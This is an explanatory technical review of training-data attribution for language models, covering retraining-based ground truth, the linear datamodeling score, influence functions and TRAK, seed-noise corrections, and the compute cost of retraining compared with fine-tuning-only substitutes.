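# Retraining as ground truth for training-data attribution in language models: its cost and cheaper substitutes

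## What retraining is meant to measure

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, affects a machine-learning model's output. If a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, for example, attribution can help find the handful of training documents that may have caused the error. Developers use the results to debug models, catch mislabelled or poisoned data, and choose better training sets. The output under study is called the query. For a language model, it is usually a piece of text together with the model's loss on it, a number that is lower when the model predicts the text better.

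Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, trace the field back to the counterfactual question of how a model would behave if its training set had lacked some data points or included extra ones. Searching for documents that resemble the query doesn't answer this, because removing a near-copy of the query may make no difference if the training set holds ten others like it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model on the altered data and compare its behavior with the original model's.

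Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a large and broad body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that continues from the pretrained weights on a narrower dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines the random choices in a run: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, and the resulting variation in output is called seed noise.

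The seed controls different things in different experiments. In one set of runs in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) fine-tune GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for three epochs (passes over the data) on a random half of 4,656 chunks of Wikipedia text. Every run starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the seed controls only data order and dropout.

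### Leaving data out

The simplest experiment is leave-one-out retraining. Write D for the full training set, z for one example in it, and f(q; D) for the output on query q of a model trained on D. The leave-one-out score is

LOO(z) = f(q; D without z) − f(q; D).

If f is the loss, a positive score means the model does worse on the query without z, so z was helping. Scoring every example this way takes a new training run for each one.

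Subset retraining removes far more data at once. The experimenter draws a random subset of the training set, commonly half of it, trains a model on that subset, records the model's output on the query, and repeats with new subsets. With half-size subsets, each example is present in about half of the runs and absent from the rest, so every run gives some information about every example. The same models can be reused for any number of queries.

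The two experiments can give different results for the same document. If a document has an exact duplicate elsewhere in the training set, leave-one-out retraining gives both copies a score near zero, because the other copy always remains in the training set. With random halves, the duplicate is missing from about half the runs, and the document's effect shows up in those.

### The linear datamodeling score

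An attribution method is an algorithm that estimates such effects, usually from gradients and without retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking a method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares the method's predictions with the results of subset retraining.

Let f(q; S, ξ) be the output on query q of a model trained on subset S with seed ξ, and let F(S) be the average of that output over seeds. The attribution method gives each example z a score τ(z). Its prediction for a whole subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

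G(S) = Σ τ(z), over all z in S.

Now draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, all of the same size. The score for query q is

LDS(q) = ρ( [G(S₁), …, G(Sₘ)], [F(S₁), …, F(Sₘ)] ),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, that is, the correlation between the ranks of the two lists. The reported LDS is the average over many queries.

A toy case with invented numbers makes this concrete. The training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, and a model trained on none of them would have a loss of 3.00 on the query. An attribution method scores them −0.50, −0.20, −0.10 and +0.10, where a negative score means that including the example lowers the loss (the reverse of the leave-one-out sign). Four subsets of two examples each give:

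| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.70 | 2.30 | 1 | 2.45 | 1 |
| A, D | −0.40 | 2.60 | 2 | 2.80 | 3 |
| B, C | −0.30 | 2.70 | 3 | 2.60 | 2 |
| C, D | 0.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 2.95 | 4 |

The method ranks the middle two subsets in the wrong order. If d is the difference between the two ranks in each row, the squared differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

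The LDS depends only on how the losses are ordered. The predicted losses here are off by as much as 0.20, and the LDS would be the same if every score were ten times larger, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee that a method gets the size of an effect right. The example also shows why F has to be an average over seeds. If a single unrepresentative run on A and D had given a loss of 2.55 instead of 2.80, the ranks would have matched and the method would have scored 1.

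The LDS is also limited because it sums the scores of individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that individual scores lose some of the joint effects of examples, and gives a case with six subsets, four with a utility of one and two with a utility of zero. To illustrate how those numbers could arise, suppose A and B are duplicates, C and D are duplicates, and the model answers the query correctly only if it has seen one from each pair. Of the six possible two-example subsets, AB and CD fail and the other four succeed. By symmetry all four examples deserve the same score, so every subset has the same sum and the method can't rank them. A predictor that scored each subset as a whole could get all six right. Because the LDS tests only sums, capturing joint effects wouldn't improve a method's LDS.

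### What the attribution methods compute

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out result from a single trained model. Imagine a dial that sets how much one example counts in the training loss. If training has reached the minimum of that loss, turning the dial down a little moves the minimum a little. The influence function takes the rate of that movement and extrapolates to the point where the example is gone. For N training examples, the estimated change in the weights is (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the query output gives the estimated change in the query:

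(1/N) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the Hessian term as the resistance of the other training points, so an example has more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction the rest of the data barely constrains. The derivation assumes that a unique minimum exists and that training has reached it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls these assumptions unrealistic for neural networks. In practice, people put the final weights of one run into the formula anyway.

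The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to store or invert for a model with billions of parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it. As the name of an attribution method, "EK-FAC" refers to influence functions computed with this approximation. Vary and colleagues apply it to the 48 linear layers inside GPT-2 small's transformer and leave out the embeddings. Its scores, averaged over ten models, reach an LDS of 0.464 on their Wikipedia task, which gives a rough idea of a respectable result.

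TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, approximates the model's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values. This turns the problem into logistic regression with each example's gradient as its features, and logistic regression already had a good closed-form approximation to leave-one-out. A random projection first shrinks the gradients from millions of entries to a few thousand. TRAK then averages the results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the small scores to zero. The cutoff is the value that gives the highest LDS on the models already trained, so TRAK is tuned on a version of the metric used to evaluate it.

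### How retraining became the standard

In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out how a regression would change if one data point were removed, mostly on tiny datasets. Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning and checked it against retraining. They used a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits and picked one test image it got wrong. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

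They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, and reported a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. In that experiment, they removed each image and trained for another 30,000 steps from the network's existing weights, rather than from scratch. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it gives little evidence of what the network would have become if it had never seen the image.

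In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used retraining instead of gradients. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled training photographs. For each test image, they then fitted a linear model, the "datamodel", that predicts the classifier's output only from the list of training images it had seen. On new random halves, the predictions correlated with the average retrained outputs at above 0.99. In a harder test, which removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98.

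This second result matters for the LDS because the LDS uses random halves of the data, while someone auditing a model usually wants to know about a few particular documents. On CIFAR-10, scores that predicted the results of training on random halves well also predicted the results of targeted removals well. These were small networks that took 17 seconds each to train, and the result may not carry over to language models.

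Park and colleagues turned the same set-up into a test for any attribution method. They found that inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, that comparing scores with leave-one-out values takes too much computation at scale, and that results on the usual side tasks, such as finding mislabelled data, depend too much on the details of the task. So they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and computed the LDS. Methods based on influence functions did much worse than datamodels, while TRAK came close to datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

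Bae and colleagues also adopted the LDS, citing computational and conceptual problems with leave-one-out scores, and by 2026 Vary and colleagues described it as the standard metric. It is still used mainly on small models. Cheng and colleagues judged repeated retraining infeasible for large language models but still valuable as ground truth in smaller settings, such as a 100-million-parameter model on a fine-tuning dataset.

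### Three questions under one word

Koh and Liang's small network points to a problem throughout data attribution. "Influence" can mean at least three things, and a method can be right about one and wrong about another. This section follows *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) in separating attribution to the training algorithm, to the training trajectory, and to the final model.

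Subset retraining with many seeds measures an example's average effect over possible training runs. Ilyas and colleagues state explicitly that datamodels describe a class of models rather than a specific one. The same applies to the LDS, because F is an average over seeds. The average effect is the right quantity for somebody deciding whether to include a dataset in the next training run.

Someone investigating an existing model may care more about an example's effect in the one run that produced it. Measuring that effect means keeping the seed and data order fixed and removing only the example from the batches it was in. Bae and colleagues express this by giving every update from example z a weight of 1 + ε, where ε = 0 is the original run and ε = −1 is the run without z. Unrolling methods estimate the difference between the two runs by differentiating back through all the later training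 steps. The effect can depend on when in training the example appeared, which influence functions cannot represent. The effect in a single run can also differ sharply from the average over seeds. If an example raises the query loss by 0.1 under half of all seeds and lowers it by 0.1 under the other half, its average effect is zero, but it changes the loss by 0.1 in every run.

The remaining question is how sensitive the finished model is. Wei and colleagues start from the common case where an outsider has downloaded a model and has no means of rerunning its training. Such a person can't go back in time to find out what an example contributed. What they can do is train the model a little more, once on the full data and once without z, and compare:

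sensitivity(z) = average over seeds of [ g(θ after more training without z) − g(θ after more training on everything) ],

where θ stands for the weights and g for the output on the query. The second term is there because most models have not fully converged, and would change with more training whatever the data. A document may have contributed a great deal and still score low on this measure. The weights already hold what the model learned from it, and a few more steps without it needn't erase that. Koh and Liang's experiment with the small network belongs here, which makes its 0.86 weak evidence about retraining from scratch.

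Each of the less compute-intensive substitutes for full retraining addresses one of these questions. Retraining only the fine-tuning stage estimates an average over runs, with the pretrained checkpoint held fixed. Retraining small proxy models also estimates an average over runs, but for a different model from the one of interest. Replaying a run with the same seed and data order, minus one example, gives the effect of removing that example from that run. Further training measures the sensitivity of the finished model. So does the tail-patch score, which is how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of a target text. The proximal Bregman response function also concerns the finished model. It gives the weights the model settles at when one example counts for less and a penalty keeps the model close to its current predictions and weights.

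## How many training runs a score needs, and what they cost

Almost all the computation behind an LDS goes into training the models whose outputs the attribution method has to predict. With M subsets, R seeds for each subset, a share α of the data in every subset, and a cost C for one run on the full data, the total is

cost = M × R × α × C.

The formula includes the share α because training on half of the data for the same number of epochs takes half as many steps. For a language model, C is about 6 × P × T floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and about four to compute the gradient.

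Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. For their text tasks, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with five seeds each. If each subset were half the full training set, the same design would require 500 half-length runs, which equal 250 full runs, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of training compute estimates, lists the same figure for GPT-4, so grading attribution methods on one fairly small language model would take about as much computation as GPT-4's training is estimated to have taken.

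The largest data centre of December 2025 could run the whole 7-billion-parameter design in about a day and a half, by Lee's (2025) estimate in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. But the factor of 250 applies to a model of any size, so the same design for GPT-4 would occupy that data centre for about a year. For Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an estimate it labels speculative, it would take about seven years.

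Fine-tuning a small model takes very little compute by comparison. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small 8,000 times, on 400 random halves of WikiText-2 with 20 seeds each. Each half holds 2,328 chunks. They follow the set-up of Bae and colleagues, who limit a chunk to 512 tokens, so a three-epoch run processes about 3.6 million tokens and takes 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. All 8,000 runs together take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the compute budget for the 7-billion-parameter model. A single half-size pretraining run of that model takes about 2,000 times as much compute as the entire fine-tuning experiment.

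A few evaluations fall between these extremes. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains GPT-2 small from scratch on WikiText-103, which has 119 million tokens (232,585 sequences of 512). One pass over that text takes about 33 times as much compute as one of the fine-tuning runs, but the text is only about one seventeen-thousandth as long as in the 2-trillion-token example.

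The LDS is one of the ways to use retraining that takes less compute, because the same trained models can be used to grade every attribution method. Bae and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which they deleted the examples a method ranked highest, retrained the network, and checked whether it now got a test image wrong. With 100 test images, six removal sizes and three seeds, this test needs as many as 1,800 runs for each method, because the methods rank different examples highest.

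Producing attribution scores by retraining takes even more compute than checking them. Park and colleagues fitted datamodels to 30,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This took 525,000 minutes on one GPU, about a year, and reached an LDS of 0.14. TRAK reached 0.19 in two days. A few hundred retrained models are enough to grade a set of scores, but far too few to estimate each example's effect accurately from retraining alone.

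Some researchers have responded by dropping retraining as a test for large models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) judge it infeasible to scale the LDS much further. Their benchmark for attribution on language models, *DATE-LM*, tests methods on practical tasks such as finding toxic examples in a training set. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 to validate the code in *Bergson*, their software library for attribution. For models too large for that, they supply a retrieval test on synthetic facts, which checks whether a method finds the training documents that logically entail a given statement. A retrieval test involves no retraining, so a good result doesn't establish that removing those documents would change the model.

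### Why one run per subset is not enough

Dropping from five seeds to one would cut the bill by a factor of five. The price is a lower score. Write the output of one run as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where F(S) is the average over seeds for subset S, and ε is the deviation of this particular run, which averages to zero. Let σ_F² be the variance of F from subset to subset. This is the signal, the thing that attribution methods try to predict. Let σ_ε² be the variance of ε, the seed noise. The noise-to-signal ratio is λ_noise = σ_ε² / σ_F².

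Averaging R runs per subset leaves the signal alone and divides the noise variance by R, so the averaged outputs have variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The attribution method's predictions G(S) know nothing about the seeds of the retraining runs, so the noise adds nothing, on average, to the covariance between predictions and outputs. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The numerator stays the same while one of the standard deviations in the denominator grows, which gives

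observed correlation = Cov(G, F) / (σ_G √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)) = true correlation / √(1 + λ_noise / R).

Vary and colleagues trace this effect, called attenuation, to Charles Spearman's 1904 work. The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves rather than their ranks. Adding subsets doesn't reduce the attenuation, because even with infinitely many subsets and five seeds each, the observed correlation would converge to the attenuated value.

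Vary and colleagues measured the noise ratio on three tasks: ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10; BERT, an older text model, fine-tuned on QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence answers a question; and GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Putting their median ratios over queries into the formula gives the share of the true correlation that survives:

| Task | λ_noise | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
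|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, the seed matters more than the choice of training images. A perfect attribution method would score only about 0.77 with five seeds, and less than half its true score with one. On the two text tasks, five seeds are nearly enough.

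Much of the difference probably comes from the starting weights. The CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights and train on randomly flipped, shifted and partly masked images, while every BERT or GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained checkpoint. This is a guess, because the tasks differ in other ways too. If random starting weights cause the noise in the CIFAR-10 runs, pretraining a language model may be much noisier than fine-tuning one. It would then need more seeds, and each run would also cost more. Vary and colleagues report no noise ratio for a language model trained from scratch.

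In practice, budgets have limited the number of seeds. Bae and colleagues used 100 seeds per subset for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and five for text. They used as many as they could afford because the scores of several methods kept rising with more seeds. Park and colleagues also got lower scores in an experiment with one model per subset than with their usual average over five.

For a given query, attenuation lowers every method's score by the same factor, which keeps their ranking the same but makes them harder to tell apart. With one seed on CIFAR-10, a true gap of 0.04 between two methods shrinks to 0.02, while the error from using a limited number of subsets does not shrink. The factor also varies between queries, so two methods that do well on different queries can still swap ranks when scores are averaged.

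Seed noise can explain only part of the difference between papers' scores. Quirke and colleagues report an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, while Vary and colleagues report 0.464. At a noise ratio of 0.39, using one seed instead of five would only lower 0.464 to about 0.41. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the batch size (64 versus 8) or the ten-model averaging behind the higher score. Scores from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when the model, text and method are nominally the same.

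Seed noise affects leave-one-out retraining most. As a rough estimate, if the effects of the 4,656 WikiText-2 chunks add up and each chunk moves the loss on a query up or down by one unit, choosing a random half of them moves the loss by about √4656 / 2 ≈ 34 units. At a noise ratio of 0.39, the seed moves it by √0.39 × 34 ≈ 21 units. Averaging about 900 runs with a given chunk and 900 without it would only reduce the noise in the difference to the size of that chunk's effect. Bae and colleagues also observed that retraining noise often exceeds the effect of removing one example, and that LDS values drop sharply when each subset leaves out only one example. Fixing the seed avoids the noise, but the result then holds for only one run.

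### Subtracting the seed noise

The usual remedy is to average more runs per subset. But with a fixed number of runs, using more seeds per subset means using fewer subsets. For example, 500 runs can cover 100 subsets with five seeds each or 25 subsets with 20 seeds each. Too few seeds leave a bias, and too few subsets make the correlation noisy. Vary and colleagues prove that with the best split between seeds and subsets, their bound on the error falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

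Their alternative is to measure the noise and subtract it, which takes only two seeds per subset:

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the output among the runs that differ only in seed.
2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate σ_ε².
3. Average the runs within each subset, and compute the variance of these averages from subset to subset. This estimates σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.
4. Subtract σ_ε²/R, which leaves an estimate of σ_F².
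5. Compute the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

Suppose, for illustration, that each subset is trained with two seeds, the variance between seeds is 3.43, and the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.715 across subsets. Averaging two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.715, so the signal variance is 2.715 − 1.715 = 1. Correcting for the remaining noise raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(2.715/1) ≈ 0.49.

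Two runs give a very poor estimate of the noise for any one subset, but averaging over a few hundred subsets gives a good estimate, so two seeds per subset are enough. The error bound now falls as N^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many runs instead of eight.

The LDS uses the Spearman correlation, so a conversion is still needed. If the predictions and the true average outputs together follow a two-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution, then

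Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson / 2).

A Pearson correlation of 0.49 converts to a Spearman correlation of about 0.48. The difference is small at these values, but the whole correction depends on the conversion being roughly right.

Researchers comparing a new method with published results may prefer the attenuated five-seed score to the true one. They can compute it from the same two seeds by dividing the corrected correlation by √(1 + λ_noise/5). This adds back the noise present with five seeds and lowers the example's 0.49 to 0.38.

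To test this, Vary and colleagues trained models on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each for CIFAR-10, and on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each for each of QNLI and WikiText-2, for a total of 28,000 runs. They computed reference scores from one group of seeds and estimates from another, so that shared noise couldn't make the estimates look more accurate than they were. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds.

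Estimating the five-seed score from two seeds took 2 to 5 times fewer runs than computing it directly, at the same accuracy. On WikiText-2, it took 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer. Much of this reduction comes from using fewer seeds, since going from five to two would cut the runs by a factor of 2.5 if both approaches needed the same number of subsets. The method's contribution is making the two-seed estimate accurate enough to replace the direct five-seed calculation.

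### Correcting for a small number of subsets

Even without seed noise, the Spearman correlation from a limited number of subsets is too low on average when the true correlation is positive. This happens because the Spearman correlation multiplies each subset's predicted rank by its actual rank, and each rank counts how many other subsets fall below it. Multiplying the two counts pairs each comparison of predictions with a comparison of outcomes. Most of these pairs compare the subset with two different subsets, but a few use the same subset for both comparisons.

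Those few pairs measure something else, Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order, minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. With M subsets, the average result is therefore a mixture:

expected Spearman = ((M − 2) × true Spearman + 3 × true tau) / (M + 1).

Tau is usually the smaller of the two, so it drags the result down. Vary and colleagues compute tau from the same subsets and solve for the true Spearman correlation, using a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

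corrected Spearman = ((M + 1) × observed Spearman − 3 × observed tau) / (M − 2).

The toy case from the previous section had four subsets and a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The method ordered five of the six pairs of subsets correctly and one wrongly, so tau is 4/6. The corrected value is (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 4/6) / 2 = 1.0, which overstates the method's accuracy because it ordered one pair wrongly. The formula is right on average over many draws of subsets, but any one estimate from four subsets can be far off.

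For weak correlations in normally distributed data, tau is about two thirds of the Spearman correlation, so the bias is roughly 1/(M + 1) of the true score. That is 20% with four subsets, 3% with 32 and 1% with 100. Even a 3% bias can matter, because an LDS is an average over many queries (2,000 on CIFAR-10), and averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, bias was the larger part of the remaining error.

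Removing it reduced the number of subsets needed. When scoring TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction matched the accuracy of 96 without it, and as few as four gave a typical error of 3.2%. But each subset's output was an average over all 40 seeds, so four subsets took 160 half-size runs, as much compute as 80 full ones. A follow-up with five seeds per subset showed similar gains for three attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All of these experiments used small image networks. Vary and colleagues also measured the error against the score on all 300 subsets, the same 300 from which they drew the smaller samples, so the figures leave out the error in the 300-subset score itself.

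### Forecasting the score of a larger ensemble

Attribution scores are noisy too. They depend on which trained model supplies the gradients and, in TRAK, on the random projection. Researchers reduce this noise by computing the scores several times, from separately trained models, and averaging them. The result is an attribution ensemble. For an ensemble of E members, the arithmetic is the same as for seeds, with c as the noise-to-signal ratio of the attribution scores:

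score with E members ≈ score with unlimited members / √(1 + c/E).

Vary and colleagues estimate c from the differences between members. Subtracting one member's predictions from another's cancels what they share and leaves only noise. Once c is known, they can forecast the score of a large ensemble of E members by multiplying the score of a small ensemble of K members by √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E)). For example, if c were 2, a score of 0.31 with two members would give a forecast of 0.40 with ten.

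Forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was the version of TRAK that uses one model per member. Its scores on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that estimating c took five members.

The forecast estimates how well a large ensemble would do without building it, but getting the better attributions still requires training the other members. For a large pretrained model, even two members may be impractical, because each EK-FAC member in these experiments is a separately trained model and a developer normally has only one.

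### How far the savings go

The assumption of a normal distribution is the weakest. Averaging over more seeds makes the outputs look more normal on CIFAR-10 but less normal on WikiText-2, which suggests that the true averages on WikiText-2 aren't normally distributed. The practical effect seems small so far. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method, ensemble size and number of seeds, the gap between the Pearson and Spearman scores stayed within 0.006 of the gap expected under a normal distribution. The largest deviations were on WikiText-2, the only one of the three tasks in which the model generates text.

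The WikiText-2 runs also reuse the same 20 seeds for every subset, while the proofs assume that the subsets are independent. A seed that raises the loss equally on all subsets doesn't affect the correlation, and Vary and colleagues subtract such shifts before they estimate the noise, but subtler dependence could remain.

The correction might work less well for very noisy models. In the experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, because dividing by a value close to zero would make the score extremely large. When λ_noise/R exceeds 3, this limit takes effect and some attenuation remains in the score. With two seeds, the threshold is a noise ratio of 6, less than twice the CIFAR-10 median.

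No model in these tests is larger than GPT-2 small. Even if the savings carried over fully to the 7-billion-parameter example, a 2- to 5-fold reduction would still leave 50 to 125 full pretraining runs instead of 250. Combining both corrections, with 32 subsets and two seeds each, would reduce this to 32 full runs, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though nobody has shown that such a small design works on a language model. The smallest design for which the formulas are defined, three subsets with two seeds each, takes as much compute as three full runs. These savings are useful for comparing attribution methods on small models, and could make such comparisons much more careful. But the compute required would still grow in proportion to that of pretraining, and reducing it from 250 runs to 1% of one run would take a factor of 25,000.

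### Tuning attribution methods without retraining

Retraining can also be used to tune an attribution method, by trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest LDS. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the settings matter for influence functions, TRAK and two other gradient-based methods, on small image networks and on GPT-2. It used 50 retrained models to score each setting.

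The LDS depends heavily on the settings. For one version of influence functions, changing one setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled it. The best settings also differ between tasks. Taking the gradients from the fifth epoch worked best for a simple network on handwritten digits but badly for ResNet-9 on photographs of cats and dogs.

Wang and colleagues call a conventional search for an attribution method's best setting prohibitively expensive. The retrained models don't depend on the attribution method, so one batch of them can score every setting, and the expense doesn't grow with the number of settings. But the best setting changes with the model and the data, so a large model would need its own batch of retrained models, which nobody can afford.

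The number that tripled the LDS is the regularization strength. Influence functions multiply by the inverse of the Hessian, and in directions where the loss is almost flat, this means dividing by almost zero. Tiny errors in those directions can swamp the result. The standard fix is to add a constant δ to the curvature in every direction, which changes the score to

∇f(q)ᵀ (Ĥ + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where Ĥ is an approximation to the Hessian and I is the identity matrix. If δ is too small, the flat directions dominate. If it is too large, it drowns out the curvature, and the score becomes a plain product of two gradients.

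This setting also explains an odd result in TRAK. Park and colleagues had found that keeping more detail in the compressed gradients could lower the LDS, but their default for δ was zero. Wang and colleagues found that more detail does help when δ is chosen properly.

To choose δ without retraining, they start from a condition under which raising δ increases the correlation with the retrained outputs. One side of the condition depends on retrained models. The other side needs only the model at hand:

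ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃), where tₖ = ∇f(q)ᵀ (Ĥ + δI)⁻ᵏ Ĥ ∇f(q).

ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when δ is so large that all directions count equally, and it is low when a few flat directions dominate. To choose δ, one computes ξ for a range of values of δ, averages it over some test examples, and picks the δ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 because it worked; the theory doesn't single it out. It replaces the side of the condition that nobody can compute without retraining. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since ξ changes quickly around the middle and all three thresholds lead to similar values of δ.

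They tested the recipe in six settings, from logistic regression on handwritten digits up to ResNet-9 and a model that generates piano music, with both influence functions and TRAK. The chosen δ generally gave a much better LDS than no regularization, and often came close to the best possible LDS. Fixed rules based on the size of the curvature, such as setting δ to its median, worked in some settings and failed in others.

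None of the six settings is a model of ordinary text. The recipe covers only δ, not the choice of epoch or the amount of compression, and it does not estimate the LDS that the tuned method will reach. Wang and colleagues had to retrain models to find out that their choices were good, a check that is not available to a developer who applies the recipe to a large language model.

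## Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

Researchers can get retraining ground truth for a language model with a tiny fraction of the compute that full retraining takes, by repeating only the fine-tuning stage. They fine-tune one pretrained checkpoint many times on random subsets of a small dataset, then test attribution methods against the resulting models. The checkpoint is pretrained only once, usually by someone else.

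Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, and let A(θ₀, S, ξ) be the weights after fine-tuning on subset S with seed ξ. An attribution method has to predict

F(S) = average over ξ of f(q; A(θ₀, S, ξ)).

Every run starts from the same pretrained weights θ₀, so F(S) measures the effect of the fine-tuning data given those weights. No run removes a pretraining document, so the runs give no direct evidence about the effect of pretraining documents. Starting from θ₀ also affects the scores of fine-tuning documents. If the model learned the date of a battle in pretraining, removing a fine-tuning document that repeats the date may change nothing.

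Retraining only the fine-tuning stage measures the right quantity for a developer choosing data to fine-tune an existing model. It becomes a substitute for full retraining when people use it to decide which attribution method to trust on pretraining data.

### The GPT-2 and WikiText-2 protocol

In a setup that Vary and colleagues later reused, Bae and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2 small from its public checkpoint for three epochs on random halves of WikiText-2's 4,656 chunks. Each run takes 873 updates with batches of eight. Vary and colleagues then switch off dropout and record the model's loss on 481 validation documents, which serve as the queries. They compare these losses with EK-FAC scores from models fine-tuned on all 4,656 chunks.

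The result is reproducible. Vary and colleagues scored 0.464 with a ten-model EK-FAC average, close to the 0.468 they cite as the earlier result for this set-up.

Removing half of the data is a drastic change, and other experiments remove much less. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) fine-tunes a 92-million-parameter model in the style of GPT-2 on 2,048 examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. It removes a random 1% or 5% of them, about 20 or 100 stories. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods usually stays the same across subset sizes.

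When Quirke and colleagues validated Bergson against their 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, they scored four methods on 50 queries:

| Method | How it estimates an example's effect | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of the fine-tuning run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final checkpoint | 0.257 |
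| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's score is suspiciously high for a method that predicts an average over seeds. At the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues measured on WikiText-2, even a perfect predictor of that average would score only about 0.85 against single runs. MAGIC probably scores higher because the 400 runs share a seed with the run it differentiates through. Bergson's training code can remove an example by setting its loss to zero, which leaves the data order and the batches unchanged. Vary and colleagues also say that the Bergson implementation reuses the same seeds for every subset.

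If so, the table measures effects within one particular run. MAGIC uses that run's exact data order, while EK-FAC uses only the final weights. Part of the gap between them then comes from the choice of ground truth, and the gap would probably shrink if each subset's result were averaged over many seeds.

### Ten thousand fine-tuning runs as training data

Fine-tuning runs can be short enough to repeat thousands of times, so researchers can train an attribution method on the results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* with a method called AirRep. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, separately on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples. With two epochs and batches of 32, each run takes about 63 updates.

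AirRep is a small text encoder, with about 30 million parameters, that turns each example into a vector. It learns from pairs of fine-tuned models to predict which of two subsets gives a lower loss on a query. Seed noise can put a pair in the wrong order, so Sun and colleagues ignore pairs whose normalised losses are nearly equal and give more weight to pairs whose losses are further apart.

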